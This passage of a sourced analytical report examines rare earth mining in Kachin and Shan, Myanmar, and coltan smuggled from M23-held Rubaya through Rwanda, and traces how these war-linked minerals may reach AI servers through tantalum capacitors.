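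Outsiders can rarely visit the mines, so researchers measure them using satellite images. Crisis Group used images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program that records infrared as well as visible light. Plants reflect far more infrared than bare soil does, so cleared slopes stand out. Crisis Group identified the mined ground with a neural network, following a method that Gallwey and colleagues developed in 2020 for small-scale mines in Ghana. By this measure, mines covered 1,622 hectares of Kachin in 2018 and 3,565 hectares in 2025.

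Myanmar Witness (2025), a project that investigates the conflict from open sources, reports 260 square kilometers of mined area in 2018 and 467 in 2024 in the same part of Kachin. Its 2024 figure is 13 times Crisis Group's 2025 figure of about 36 square kilometers. Myanmar Witness probably outlined whole mining districts, including the forest between the pools. The totals are not comparable, but both sources show the mined area roughly doubling. Mined area does not measure output, because an exhausted slope can stay bare for years.

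Counts of mines also depend on the method. ISP-Myanmar searched Google Earth for collection pits and found 126 sites from before 2021 and 371 by the end of 2024. Its count of new sites rose from 11 in 2020 to 135 in 2021 and fell back to 11 in 2022, perhaps partly because Google updates its images irregularly. By July 2026 the Stimson Center had mapped more than 600 rare earth mines across all of Myanmar, including Shan State, which is south of Kachin and where mining is newer.

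### How much of the world's supply comes from Myanmar?

Published figures for Myanmar's share range from 6% to 87%, mostly because they use different totals. The low figures are shares of world production of all rare earths, most of which, by weight, are cheap light elements. Adamas Intelligence's *Future of rare earths production in Myanmar remains a major wildcard* gives one share for the elements used in magnets and another for dysprosium and terbium alone. The highest figures, from ISP-Myanmar, are shares of China's imports, so they exclude what China mines itself. S&P Global's *Myanmar's rare earths could serve as strategic hedge for India* (2026) gives a later figure for imports.

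| Myanmar's share of | Share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths mined worldwide | 7% | 2024 | Johnston |
| All rare earths mined worldwide | Just under 6% | 2025 | Johnston |
| The four magnet rare earths mined worldwide | Nearly 20% | 2023 | Adamas Intelligence |
| Dysprosium and terbium mined worldwide | 57% | 2023 | Adamas Intelligence |
| Dysprosium and terbium mined worldwide | Over 40% | 2024 | IEA |
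| China's rare earth imports | 60–87%, depending on the year | 2017–2024 | ISP-Myanmar |
| China's rare earth imports | 52.8% | 2025 | S&P Global |

Crisis Group reports that by 2021 Myanmar was China's largest source of heavy rare earth feedstock, counting both imports and China's own mines, but it does not give Myanmar's percentage share.

Myanmar's share of dysprosium and terbium mining is the most useful measure of how much the world depends on its heavy rare earths. The drop from 57% to just over 40% may be partly real, but the two figures come from different organizations, and 2023 was an unusual year. Myanmar publishes no reliable production data, so analysts such as those at USGS estimate its output from China's import records. These estimates count concentrate held up at a closed border as output for the year it crosses. Border closures held down shipments in 2022, and exports more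 than tripled in 2023, so some of the 2023 total was probably mined earlier. Myanmar's share averaged 35% over the five years before 2023, according to Adamas Intelligence.

Myanmar and China together mine around 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, according to the IEA. Myanmar accounts for over 40%, so the two countries mine similar amounts. Losing Myanmar's supply would be a serious shock for China's refineries, but they would still have a large domestic source.

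### Harm to workers and slopes

The mines pay well by local standards. The worker who spoke to Global Witness earned 3,800 yuan a month (about $600 at the time), roughly twice the average wage in Myanmar. War and the collapse of the formal economy have since pushed more people toward the mines. *How war in Myanmar is driving a deadly rare earth mining boom* (Fishbein and Naw, 2026) describes a man from central Myanmar who paid a broker 2,000 yuan ($290) for jobs for himself and his younger brother. Each earned about 3,000 yuan a month building roads at a mine. The man said a landslide killed his brother within weeks, but the reporters could not independently confirm his account.

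In-situ leaching weakens slopes. Clearing the trees removes the roots that hold the soil together. The injected liquid makes the hillside heavier, and its pressure pushes the grains of soil apart so they slide more easily. Heavy rain adds more weight and pressure. Two landslides at Kachin mines killed at least 35 workers in June 2024, according to EarthRights International. Companies pay 80,000 yuan for a death in a mine collapse, but residents told ISP-Myanmar that officials at several levels take a share before the family receives it.

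Workers also handle ammonium sulfate and oxalic acid with little protection. Residents and former workers report lung and kidney disease, lasting fatigue, and more miscarriages among women at the mines. Nobody has tested these reports with a systematic health study. ISP-Myanmar interviewed only 18 people because of the fighting, cut phone lines and fear of reprisals. Lung damage from acid fumes is plausible, but the interviews can't show how common these illnesses are or how many cases the mines caused.

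The same interviews describe bosses who supply drugs to workers and supervisors who demand sex from women in return for jobs. In eastern Shan, researchers have found that people were trafficked between online scam compounds and rare earth mines, according to the Stimson Center.

### Harm to rivers

The evidence on water is stronger because it includes laboratory tests. Ammonium sulfate releases other metals along with the rare earths, and the acidic waste keeps them dissolved. In 2024 EarthRights International and BRIDGE, a Kachin environmental group, took water and soil samples in Chipwi, and Naresuan University in Thailand analyzed them. Measured against a less affected sampling point, a creek downstream of the mines was extremely contaminated with arsenic, cadmium, lead and other metals, as well as radioactive elements. The polluted water also contained dysprosium, which points to the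 rare earth mines as the source.

Surface soil was much cleaner than the water. EarthRights International concludes that the waste either travels underground or goes straight into the streams. Underground pollution would be harder to stop, because it can continue after a mine closes. At one site unused for ten years, the water still carried arsenic and cadmium far above safe levels. The samples came from a few creeks and don't show how much of the pollution reaches the large rivers. The creeks flow into the N'Mai Kha, a tributary of the Irrawaddy, whose basin is home to about two-thirds of Myanmar's people.

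Farmers have lost income whether or not their crops are contaminated. Residents told ISP-Myanmar that Chinese traders refuse to buy walnuts, Sichuan pepper and other produce grown within about five miles of the mines, without testing it.

Mongabay's *Satellite data show burst of deforestation in Myanmar rare earth mining hotspots* (2025) mentions, along with the pollution in Kachin, that Thai authorities have repeatedly found arsenic in rivers that flow in from Myanmar. The arsenic more likely comes from eastern Shan State, whose rivers feed the Mekong, because the Kachin mines drain into the Irrawaddy, which reaches the sea without entering Thailand. The area of rare earth mining in Shan tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Crisis Group. In Mong Yawng, 40 kilometers from the Mekong, satellite images showed 19 new mines in 2025, according to The Nation's *Myanmar rare earth mines surge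 in rebel-held areas, fuelling toxic risks*.

Some of the arsenic may come from gold mines. Crisis Group notes that the mining boom in eastern Shan includes gold, and gold ore often contains arsenic minerals that digging and processing expose to water. Arsenic readings alone therefore can't show how much of the pollution in Thailand comes from rare earth mines. Testing the same water for dysprosium, as the Naresuan laboratory did for Chipwi, could help tell the two sources apart.

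## Who controls the Kachin mines, and how has the war affected supply?

The KIO governs Kachin's main rare earth belt, but Chinese companies run the mines. They bring technicians, machines and chemicals from China and send the concentrate back there. *‘Strategic bargaining chips’* (Fishbein and Naw, 2025) describes the usual terms, drawing on research by Patrick Meehan and Dan Seng Lawn. A company pays a lump sum to the armed group that holds the land, or forms a joint venture with businesspeople close to the group. The group provides the land, guards the mine and lets the company's workers stay. When another armed group captures the territory, it takes over this role, and the companies have to bargain again.

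### The armed groups and Beijing

The KIO's armed wing, the Kachin Independence Army (KIA), dates from 1961. It has about 15,000 soldiers, according to *Militias Assist PRC-Based Ventures Mining Rare Earth Elements in Myanmar* (Rejwan, 2025). It first fought for an independent Kachin state and now wants self-government within a federal Myanmar. A ceasefire of nearly two decades broke down in 2011, and after the military seized power in 2021 the KIA joined forces with the new pro-democracy resistance. Its income has come mainly from jade, checkpoint fees and border trade, but it also had some rare earth mines before 2024. At the end of 2023, Global Witness counted more than 40 sites in KIO territory and more than 300 in the area then known as Kachin Special Region 1, which includes Pangwa and Chipwi.

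A militia called the New Democratic Army–Kachin (NDA-K) ran Special Region 1. Its leader, Zahkung Ting Ying, had only about 1,000 men. They had left the KIA for Burma's communist party in 1968, then split from the party in 1989. In 2009 the militia became a Border Guard Force, so the military paid its soldiers and let it keep its territory. Myanmar's military therefore controlled the mines only indirectly, through a small ally.

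According to *Myanmar rebels disrupt China rare earth trade, sparking regional scramble* (Ghoshal, McPherson and colleagues, 2025), China has backed the military since the coup and sees it as a guarantor of order along the border. But China also deals directly with the armed groups that hold most of that border. The Chinese mining companies want low taxes and protection, and will pay whoever can provide them.

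### The seizure and the closed border

The KIA captured Pangwa in October 2024 and held the whole belt by the end of the year. At first it did not say what it planned for the mines (*Rebels take control of Myanmar rare earth mining hub*, 2024). Seng Li, a researcher at Chiang Mai University, thinks the KIO wanted security, money for the war and more bargaining power. He presented his findings at a conference that Bangkok Tribune covered in *New regulation to curb RE mining impacts in EAO-controlled areas in Myanmar* (2026).

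Most of the Chinese miners went home when the fighting began in mid-October, and China then blocked ore from Myanmar at the border, according to *October Imports of Unlisted Rare Earth Oxides Significantly Reduced MoM* (2024), a note by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). China also stopped deliveries to Myanmar. Zung Ting, a Kachin activist who spoke at the same conference as Seng Li, said the KIA could no longer get chemicals, bulldozers or excavators. Leaching needs a constant supply of ammonium sulfate, so the mines could not keep working and store their output until the border reopened.

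Mining almost stopped, but Adamas Intelligence found that some concentrate still reached China, presumably from stocks. In November 2024 Myanmar supplied only 37% of China's imports of "unlisted rare earth oxides", the customs category that includes most of Myanmar's concentrate, according to SMM's *Myanmar Ore Imports in November Continue to Decline at an Accelerated Rate* (2024). The lowest reported figure is for February 2025, when Ghoshal and colleagues found from Chinese customs data that China imported 311 tonnes of rare earth oxides and compounds from Myanmar, 89% less than a year earlier.

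That single month overstates the shock to China's refineries, which also bought from other countries. China's total imports of unlisted rare earth oxides fell by 40%, to 4,163 tonnes, in January and February combined, according to SMM's *Unlisted Rare Earth Oxide Imports Continue to Tighten* (2025). China also still had its own mines, although Myanmar had overtaken it as the largest producer of heavy rare earth ore, according to the Stimson Center.

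### What the shock did to prices

The price of terbium oxide in China rose 21.9% between late September 2024 and March 24, 2025, to 6,550 yuan a kilogram, while the price of dysprosium oxide fell 3.2%, to 1,665 yuan. Both metals come from the same clay and cross the border in the same powder, so the closure reduced the supply of both. The difference in price changes must come mainly from demand and from the stocks buyers already held.

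Ghoshal and colleagues report that demand for dysprosium was weak during those six months. Stocks of ore were also high before the fighting started. SMM's *Significant increase in imports of unlisted rare earth oxides in September* (2024) puts China's imports for the first nine months of 2024 at 41,013 tonnes, 23% more than a year earlier. The increase of about 7,700 tonnes equaled roughly seven weeks of imports at the 2024 rate. Refineries may have used some of it immediately, but any they stored would have helped them through the winter.

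Compared with dysprosium, terbium had less stock to draw on, steadier demand, or both. Its market is also smaller, since these clays usually yield several times as much dysprosium as terbium, so a few worried buyers can move its price more easily. Without separate stock figures for the two metals, it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

These prices reflect the lost ore and not China's export licensing rules for both metals, which began in April 2025, after the period ended. They suggest that Chinese industry could lose most of its Myanmar supply for about five months without a general price spike, but they are little guide to the effects of a longer closure. In spring 2025, Adamas Intelligence's *China facing a 60% drop in rare earth concentrate imports* (2025) warned that slow exports from China were making up for the missing concentrate only "for now". It expected imports to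 plunge in the second quarter unless something changed, since the United States had also stopped sending concentrate. The situation in Kachin did change, and ore from Myanmar was already moving again.

### The KIO's taxes and the reopening

SMM's *Myanmar Ore Resumes Imports* (2025) reports that on March 26, 2025, the KIO announced that miners could export their stored ore from the next day. The KIO charged a tax of 35,000 yuan (about $4,800) a tonne, roughly a fifth of the concentrate's average February price of about $24,700 a tonne. This fits the 20% rate that Ghoshal and colleagues reported, which they said made it practically impossible for local operators to run a mine at a profit.

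The KIO may have taken more than that. In April nine members of the Kachin Resources Concern Group, a civil society organization, visited the area with the KIO's permission and found most mines still idle. Their unpublished report, which Fishbein and Naw obtained, also described a second levy of two tonnes out of every ten that crossed the border, which implies that the KIO was selling ore itself. If the KIO collected both levies in full, it took more than a third of the value.

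The companies objected that they had already paid Ting Ying's militia and would now be paying twice. Colonel Naw Bu, the KIO's spokesperson, said that the KIO then lowered its rates and let the same companies continue, but did not license new ones. He did not say what the new rates were.

According to SMM's *Imports of unlisted rare earth oxides from Myanmar increased tenfold in April* (2025), China's rare earth imports from Myanmar rose tenfold between March and April 2025, and by May they were close to the previous year's level. Much of this was old stock, though, and a full reopening took until late October, according to Crisis Group. In the first nine months of 2025 China imported over 28,000 tonnes from Myanmar. ISP-Myanmar values the trade at $620 million, down 14% from $724 million in the same months of 2024, which is a modest fall given that the trade had nearly stopped over the winter.

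(The 28,000 tonnes are more than USGS gives for Myanmar's mines in the whole of 2025, probably because customs figures count the full weight of the concentrate and USGS counts only the rare earth oxides in it.)

On these figures, the KIO could have collected at most about $134 million in cash tax, if all 28,000 tonnes had passed through its gates at the full rate. It probably collected less, because some of the ore came from other groups' territory and the KIO granted reductions. This estimate excludes income from any ore the KIO sold on its own account.

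China's imports of unlisted rare earth oxides in January and February 2026 were three times as high as a year earlier, and SMM's *Soaring Rare Earth Ore Imports in Jan-Feb 2026* (2026) described a growing surplus of ore. Deliveries from Myanmar then fell again, from 3,040 tonnes in April to 1,159 in May. SMM's *China's Rare Earth ore Imports Show Mixed Trends in H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to the rainy season, low ore prices and higher ore taxes. Some mine owners dismissed their workers.

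| Period | China's imports of unlisted rare earth oxides from all countries (tonnes) | Change from a year earlier | Situation in Kachin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5,362 | +93% | Last month before the seizure |
| February 2025 | 1,270 | −56% | Border closed, most mines idle |
| April 2025 | 6,536 | +4% | Stored ore released |
| January–February 2026 | 12,860 | +209% | Trade fully open |
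| May 2026 | 3,143 | −65% | Taxes higher, rains starting |

Myanmar's share of these imports was 37% in May 2026, the same as in November 2024. The border closure had caused the earlier low. In May 2026 the border was open, but taxes, rain and a weak market had reduced the share.

### Fighting over the mines in 2026

The military wants to retake the mining belt. In May 2026, Naw Bu said that its new commander-in-chief, General Ye Win Oo, had planned operations in five Kachin townships as part of a "100-day" campaign. One of them was Chipwi, where nearly all the rare earth mines are. Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta’s 100-day military initiative* (2026), which quotes him, mentions attacks on rare earth sites in its headline, but the clashes it lists took place in other townships, including Hpakant to the west and Bhamo and Shwegu to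 the south.

The campaign made little lasting progress there. In July the KIA and its allies retook positions on the Shwegu-Bhamo road that they had lost during a month of attacks, according to Burma News International's *Resistance forces retake key positions on Southern Kachin State frontline* (2026). In August they stopped about 150 soldiers heading for KIA territory in northern Shan State, the network reported in *KIA Intercepts Junta Offensive Heading Toward Kachin-Sagaing Border* (2026). Most of this news comes from the KIA's side, which has reason to stress its successes.

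On November 29, 2026, the military bombed two jade mining plots near Hpakant in Kachin, local people told DVB (2026), a Burmese news organization. Jade, like rare earths, earns money for the KIO. SMM does not mention fighting among its reasons for the fall in ore deliveries in May. So far, the war seems to have reduced the rare earth supply mainly through the 2024 seizure and the border closure that followed. The 2026 offensive has had little visible effect.

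Ting Ying's militia has not tried to retake the belt in force. In June 2025, a Facebook account that seemed to belong to his eldest son posted videos from the jungle about preparations for a return. A Kachin analyst told Fishbein and Naw that the militia could do little without the military's help, and that the KIO might offer the militia's leaders a share of the mining income to keep them from seeking that help.

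### The KIO's rules for miners

The KIO issued mining regulations in late 2025, with eight chapters covering everything from permits to penalties. In August 2026, Naw Bu described about 14 requirements for Chinese operators around Pangwa. Companies must keep toxic water out of streams, and must restore the land and remove their waste when they finish. They may not beat or insult workers, withhold wages, harass women or pay them less than men. They need residents' consent to mine near homes or farmland, according to Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners* (2026).

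Seng Li found that the KIO had become better at collecting taxes, managing trade and keeping track of foreigners. It still protected workers and rivers poorly, and companies still left exhausted sites without cleaning them up. Police who came to settle disputes tended to side with the Chinese operators. This is roughly what one would expect, because the KIO needs the companies' money for a war. The rules may still be of some use because villagers can appeal to them.

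The consent rule is already being tested near Jeitlwal, a village about four miles from Chipwi town, where Chinese businesspeople want to open a mine. *Residents oppose push to expand rare-earth mining near Chipwi Town* (2026) reported in June that residents had asked the KIO to intervene. Company representatives have reportedly offered people money to sign letters of support, but most have refused because they fear for their terraced fields. In 2023 the KIO's chairman canceled planned mines in Mansi township after protests, but in early 2024 the KIO suppressed protests against mining in another part of Chipwi.

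### New mines in Shan State

Mining has also spread to territory held by armed groups in Shan State that have better relations with Beijing. The largest is the United Wa State Army, which has about 30,000 soldiers and holds one enclave on the Chinese border and another on the Thai border. It had at least 26 rare earth sites by February 2025, according to Rejwan. Its smaller ally, the National Democratic Alliance Army (also called the Mongla group), had three mines in 2021 and at least 19 new ones by 2025. Both groups lease land to Chinese companies and guard the mines in return for a share of the profits or a levy.

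The newest entrant is the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA). It banned rare earth mining in its territory in May 2024, supposedly to allow time for environmental plans. In October 2025 it signed a China-brokered ceasefire and agreed to return the ruby town of Mogoke to the military, losing a major source of income. At about that time, satellite images began to show preparations for rare earth mining in Mantong township, and by July 2026 the Stimson Center had found at least 12 mines there. The TNLA has not acknowledged them. Chinese and Wa companies are reportedly involved, probably supplying the chemicals and expertise.

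The KIA's victory more likely sped up the Chinese companies' move to Shan than started it. Burma News International's *KIO to prioritize environmental safeguards in rare-earth mining* (2026) links new mines in Wa territory to the KIO's takeover, but satellite images show some Wa mines near the Thai border from mid-2023 and mid-2024, before the KIA took Pangwa. Shan has not replaced Kachin. The Stimson Center found that almost 80% of the rare earth mines that opened in Myanmar from 2022 onward are in Kachin. The Shan deposits are also reportedly poorer.

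Some of the Shan mines lie upstream of Thailand, which has begun to act against them. On November 30, 2026, it imposed controls on ammonium sulfate, oxalic acid and two other chemicals in 15 border districts, according to The Star's *Thailand curbs four mining chemicals, plans Myanmar ore checks* (2026). Two days earlier, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said Chinese President Xi Jinping had promised him support. Thai ministers said China has acknowledged that private Chinese companies run mines in the area where the pollution originates, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand to ban export of chemicals to Myanmar’s rare earths mines* (2026). The controls could slow mines that buy chemicals through Thailand, but they will hardly affect the Kachin mines, which get their chemicals from China.

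### Does Beijing pressure the KIO or protect it?

In July 2025 Reuters reported that China would buy rare earths from KIO territory only if the KIA stopped attacking Bhamo, Kachin's second-largest town. Fishbein and Naw could not confirm this, and Naw Bu called it "not entirely true". He said the talks were mainly about lower taxes and protection for Chinese companies, and that China had not threatened to stop buying. A September 2025 note from ISP-Myanmar also describes Chinese pressure on the KIO after exports fell. The border closure was also a form of pressure.

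Crisis Group argues that China has treated the KIO more gently than the TNLA and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, another group on the border. China forced both of those groups into ceasefires with the military. The KIA has signed no such agreement, which Crisis Group attributes at least partly to its rare earths. According to the Stimson Center, the KIA is the only major armed group with large rare earth interests that is still fighting the military.

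Naw Bu had an obvious reason to play down any threat, so his denial is weaker evidence than the fact that China fully reopened the trade in October 2025 without getting a ceasefire. China may well have asked for one and then dropped the demand. The KIA could also have made smaller concessions in private. The later fighting around Bhamo doesn't rule this out, because by 2026 the military was the attacker.

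### Who needs whom

The KIO needs China more than it needs any other buyer because only China can process this ore on a large scale. Indian and American interest had produced no alternative by mid-2025. The mines also depend on Chinese workers who know how to run them. Thomas Kruemmer, a rare earth specialist, told Ghoshal and colleagues that "this won't work, full stop" without them.

The KIO can survive for a while without rare earths, however, because it also has jade and gold. A member of the Kachin Resources Concern Group said in 2025 that the KIO was in no great hurry to reach a deal. China could draw on stocks and its own mines, but its refineries would need the Kachin ore more with each month. Eventually the KIO released the stored ore and lowered its taxes, and China let the trade resume even though the war went on.

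Tara Buakamsri, director of the environmental group Climate Connectors, described Myanmar as China's "own single point of failure" at the August 2026 conference. The closure doesn't support this claim for an interruption of a few months, since dysprosium became slightly cheaper while most of the mines stood idle. A closure of a year or more might have had a different effect, because China would have struggled to replace that much heavy rare earth ore quickly.

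The KIO's position has probably weakened since then. China can now buy from more mines in Shan. In May 2026 it also imported almost 2,000 tonnes of unlisted oxides from countries other than Myanmar, twice as much as in February 2025. Kachin still has the richer deposits and most of Myanmar's mines. But Crisis Group warns that Beijing is unlikely to tolerate a long interruption in supply, so the mines put the KIO at risk as well as providing it with income.

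## How do tantalum and tin from war zones reach AI servers?

The Rubaya coltan mines lie in Masisi territory in North Kivu, a Congolese province on the Rwandan border. Several Congolese armed groups made incursions there in 2023. M23 took the main roads around Rubaya late that year and the mines in April 2024, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). Coltan has since become one of M23's main sources of income, possibly the largest.

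Reports usually put Rubaya's share of the world's tantalum at about 15%. In 2024 Bintou Keita, then head of the UN mission in Congo, told the Security Council that it was over 15%, according to Legalbrief's *Rebels criminally laundering valuable minerals, UN hears*. A rough check supports this. The UN Group of Experts, which monitors sanctions on Congo, estimated that more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month went from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024, or about 1,440 tonnes a year. If a quarter of that weight is tantalum, it comes to 360 tonnes, or 14% of the 2,500 tonnes that the world mined in 2025.

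### What M23 takes at the mine

Miners dig the ore by hand and wash it at sites that M23 fighters guard. Erasto Bahati, whom M23 later made governor of North Kivu, set up levies and chose which traders could buy the ore. He also removed miners and traders he considered hostile, as the Group of Experts reported to the United Nations (2025).

A person interviewed by Global Witness said that traders pay M23 $4 a kilogram and the Rwandan government another $3. The traders must show M23's receipt at roadblocks and the border. allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026) describes how Global Witness staff rode toward the city of Goma with a smuggler who had to prove at each checkpoint that he had paid.

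The UN experts estimated in 2024 that coltan earned M23 $800,000 a month. At 120 tonnes a month, a levy of $4 a kilogram would bring in only $480,000, so the rest must come from higher rates or from other charges, such as taxes on digging. That is roughly $10 million a year in total, and the KIO could have collected many times as much from rare earths. M23 also has the support of 7,000 to 12,000 Rwandan troops, so coltan probably pays for only part of its war.

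Miners told Global Witness that M23 beats and fines people who disobey. Boechat (2026) reports in *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* that Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about Rubaya and a gold mine in South Kivu. Sixteen of them described torture or other mistreatment by M23 fighters or security guards. Amnesty also documented the deaths of 18 miners, ten of whom had allegedly been beaten to death. These totals cover both mines.

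### How Congolese coltan becomes Rwandan

Smugglers used to carry coltan through lightly guarded parts of the border. After M23 captured Goma in January 2025, they began using the city's main crossing. United Nations experts found that they generally crossed at night to avoid detection, but Global Witness describes shipments passing openly. Its staff saw Rwandan officials recording coltan that arrived from Congo. Rwanda denies supporting M23 or profiting from Congolese minerals.

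Most of the coltan goes to Kigali, the capital, where exporters often mix it with Rwandan ore. Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals, and most have relied on ITSCI, an industry scheme that puts numbered tags on bags of ore. ITSCI had stopped tagging at Rubaya, which made ore from there ineligible for legal trade. But four traders told Global Witness that their smuggled coltan received ITSCI tags in Rwanda. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although government officials are supposed to do this. Another smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed. ITSCI replied that its system works, and pointed to its incident reports and the exporters it has suspended.

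Trucks then take the coltan to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania or Mombasa in Kenya, and ships carry it mainly to China.

### How much coltan crosses the border?

Global Witness puts the total at over 2,000 tonnes. It probably extended the UN's estimate of 120 tonnes a month over the 17 months from May 2024 to September 2025, when its trade data end, which gives 2,040 tonnes. It also gives a more cautious figure of at least 1,400 tonnes for the first year of M23's control.

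The UN experts also found that M23 fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes to Rwanda in 2024, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). This much lower figure is probably the amount they could document, while the 120 tonnes a month was their estimate of the whole flow.

ITSCI disputes the estimate of 120 tonnes a month, which would have added 960 tonnes to Rwanda's exports from May to December 2024. Its tagged exports of tantalum ore from Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines. Rwanda's official coltan exports are consistent with this, because their largest increase came in 2023, from 1,305 to 2,070 tonnes. They rose to 2,384 tonnes in 2024 and 2,743 in 2025.

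Some coltan also seems to have left Rwanda unrecorded. Other countries reported importing over 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, at least 500 more than Rwanda reported exporting. This gap and the rise in official exports add up to about 830 tonnes, not far below the UN's estimate of 960. That makes the estimate plausible, but it is rough because errors in customs records could account for part of the gap.

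Smuggling probably increased in 2025. The UN experts counted nine trucks and three smaller vehicles carrying Rubaya minerals into Rwanda in the last week of March, and estimated the load at 195 tonnes. The estimate assumes every vehicle was full, the cargo may have included tin ore, and one busy week is a poor basis for an annual total.

The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) found that M23 had come to control nearly half of South Kivu's production of coltan and tin ore. M23 had refused to let the experts into its territory since January 2025, so they reported mainly what several independent sources confirmed, and they think they probably missed some abuses. Governments in the region set up an inquiry into the smuggling in August 2025 over Rwanda's objections. The experts' next report, summarized in allAfrica's *Analyse du nouveau rapport des experts de l'ONU sur la situation*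 (2026), found that M23 was still tightening its hold and that peace agreements had achieved little.

### Global Witness's investigation

The UN experts concentrated on the mines, the border and a few Rwandan buyers, while Global Witness tried to trace the coltan to electronics companies. Over a year it interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers and officials, and compared customs and trade records from several sources. Its researchers also posed as traders from Rubaya with coltan to sell.

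Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought coltan from Rubaya, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Exporter | Main evidence that it bought Rubaya coltan | Main buyer named | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee | Halcyon (United Arab Emirates) | Kanzamin gave none; Halcyon denies that the coltan came from Rubaya |
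| African Panther Resources | Five traders | Traxys (Luxembourg) | Both deny it; Traxys says it traced its purchases to Rwandan mines |
| Boss Mining Solution | One trader, and a separate finding by the UN experts | Novacore (United Arab Emirates) | Boss gave none; Novacore says it found "no anomalies" |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers | Halcyon, until February 2025 | Philbert gave none; Halcyon says it has cut ties |
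| Sunrise Metal Company | An offer to buy from an undercover researcher | Three Chinese smelters | Sunrise gave none; the smelters deny buying conflict coltan |

The case against Sunrise is the weakest. Its staff offered to buy Rubaya coltan and to help with the border crossing, which suggests experience but does not prove that Sunrise bought any. ITSCI had also reported incidents in 2024 that may point to smuggled ore. Global Witness counts Sunrise among the five companies for which it has direct evidence, but elsewhere in the report it only suspects the company.

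Eight smelters, six of them in China, processed most of Rwanda's coltan in this period. They use heat and acid to remove impurities, and produce tantalum powder, wire and ingots. Global Witness considers it likely that at least four smelters used coltan linked to the war: Jiujiang Tanbre, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ningxia Orient in China, and Ulba in Kazakhstan. All four deny it, and all eight smelters passed industry audits in 2024 and 2025.

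About five companies, including Kemet, Kyocera AVX, Vishay and Panasonic, dominate the market for tantalum capacitors. Global Witness found shipments from Ningxia Orient to Samsung and Panasonic subsidiaries in the Philippines. For other capacitor makers, it inferred the smelter from the Chinese province that the tantalum came from. Samsung said it had reviewed its dealings with Ningxia Orient and had no concerns.

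Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness linked to Rubaya, as do Sony, Toyota, Ericsson and several others. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not reply to Global Witness, though Amazon (2026) later said it was asking suppliers connected to the named smelters for more checks. Apple told Global Witness that it had instructed its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda. Ericsson pointed to the smelters' audits but promised to review the cases, while Toyota and Sony referred to their rules for suppliers. Microsoft and Apple had not replied to a separate request, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Conflict coltan from M23-controlled mines laundered through Rwanda's ITSCI scheme*.

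### Can anyone tell whether a particular server contains Rubaya tantalum?

Global Witness has good evidence that several major Rwandan exporters bought Rubaya coltan. It also shows that Rwandan coltan reached smelters that supply the electronics industry. But no record connects a bag of ore from Rubaya to the capacitors on a particular Nvidia board.

A company's smelter list usually includes every smelter its suppliers report, so a smelter can appear on Nvidia's list without having supplied the tantalum in any given accelerator. Smelters mix ore from several countries. If a batch included Rubaya coltan, practically every capacitor made from it would contain some Rubaya tantalum, but nobody outside the smelter knows which batches included it.

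The most direct documented route to AI hardware runs through Ningxia Orient, whose deputy general manager describes its customers as mainly makers of high-end computing hardware, according to Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher*. Global Witness ties Ningxia Orient to coltan from M23's mines mainly through Sunrise, so the evidence is weakest for the company with the most direct link to AI hardware. The case against Jiujiang Tanbre is stronger because it also received shipments from Traxys, whose Rwandan supplier five traders had named.

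Timing is another problem. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which runs the smelter audits, objected that coltan can spend months in a warehouse (more than a year in at least one case) and that much of Global Witness's evidence predates the escalation of the war. The link to Apple, for instance, depends on coltan that Ulba bought in 2023, when M23 did not yet hold the mines, although other armed groups were active around them. The objection is weaker for the Rwandan exporters, because several traders described sales made after M23 took Rubaya.

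Some AI servers likely contain tantalum whose sale helped fund M23. Rubaya produces a large share of the world's tantalum, most of its coltan goes through Rwanda, and China processes most of Rwanda's exports. Nobody can say how many servers contain this tantalum, or which ones.

### Why accelerators need tantalum

An accelerator's demand for current can jump, sometimes by more than 100 amperes. The ceramic capacitors beside it can supply the extra current only for the first moments, because each one stores little charge. Tantalum capacitors supply current over the next few microseconds, until the voltage converter catches up. If they supply too little, the voltage falls and the machine can crash.

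The size of the fall depends on the extra current I, the time t that the capacitors must cover, and their total capacitance C:

ΔV = I × t / C

Suppose the current rises by 100 amperes, the converter takes 5 microseconds to respond, and the voltage may fall by no more than 0.05 volts. The capacitors then need a total capacitance of 0.01 farads, which takes about 21 capacitors of 470 microfarads each, a common size. A large accelerator can draw many hundreds of amperes and a server holds several accelerators, so a server can need many more capacitors.

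A capacitor stores more charge when its conducting surfaces are larger and the insulating layer between them is thinner. To make a tantalum capacitor, a manufacturer presses fine tantalum powder into a pellet and heats it until the grains join into a rigid sponge. An electric current in a chemical bath then grows an insulating film of tantalum oxide, often less than 100 nanometers thick, over the sponge's entire inner surface. A conductive polymer fills the pores and serves as the second conductor.

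This design fits a lot of capacitance into a small part, and the polymer's low resistance lets the capacitor discharge quickly. Ceramic capacitors used for bulk storage lose much of their capacitance under voltage, while tantalum ones keep nearly all of it. Aluminum capacitors with a similar polymer can often do the same job but usually take up more space.

### The 2026 shortage

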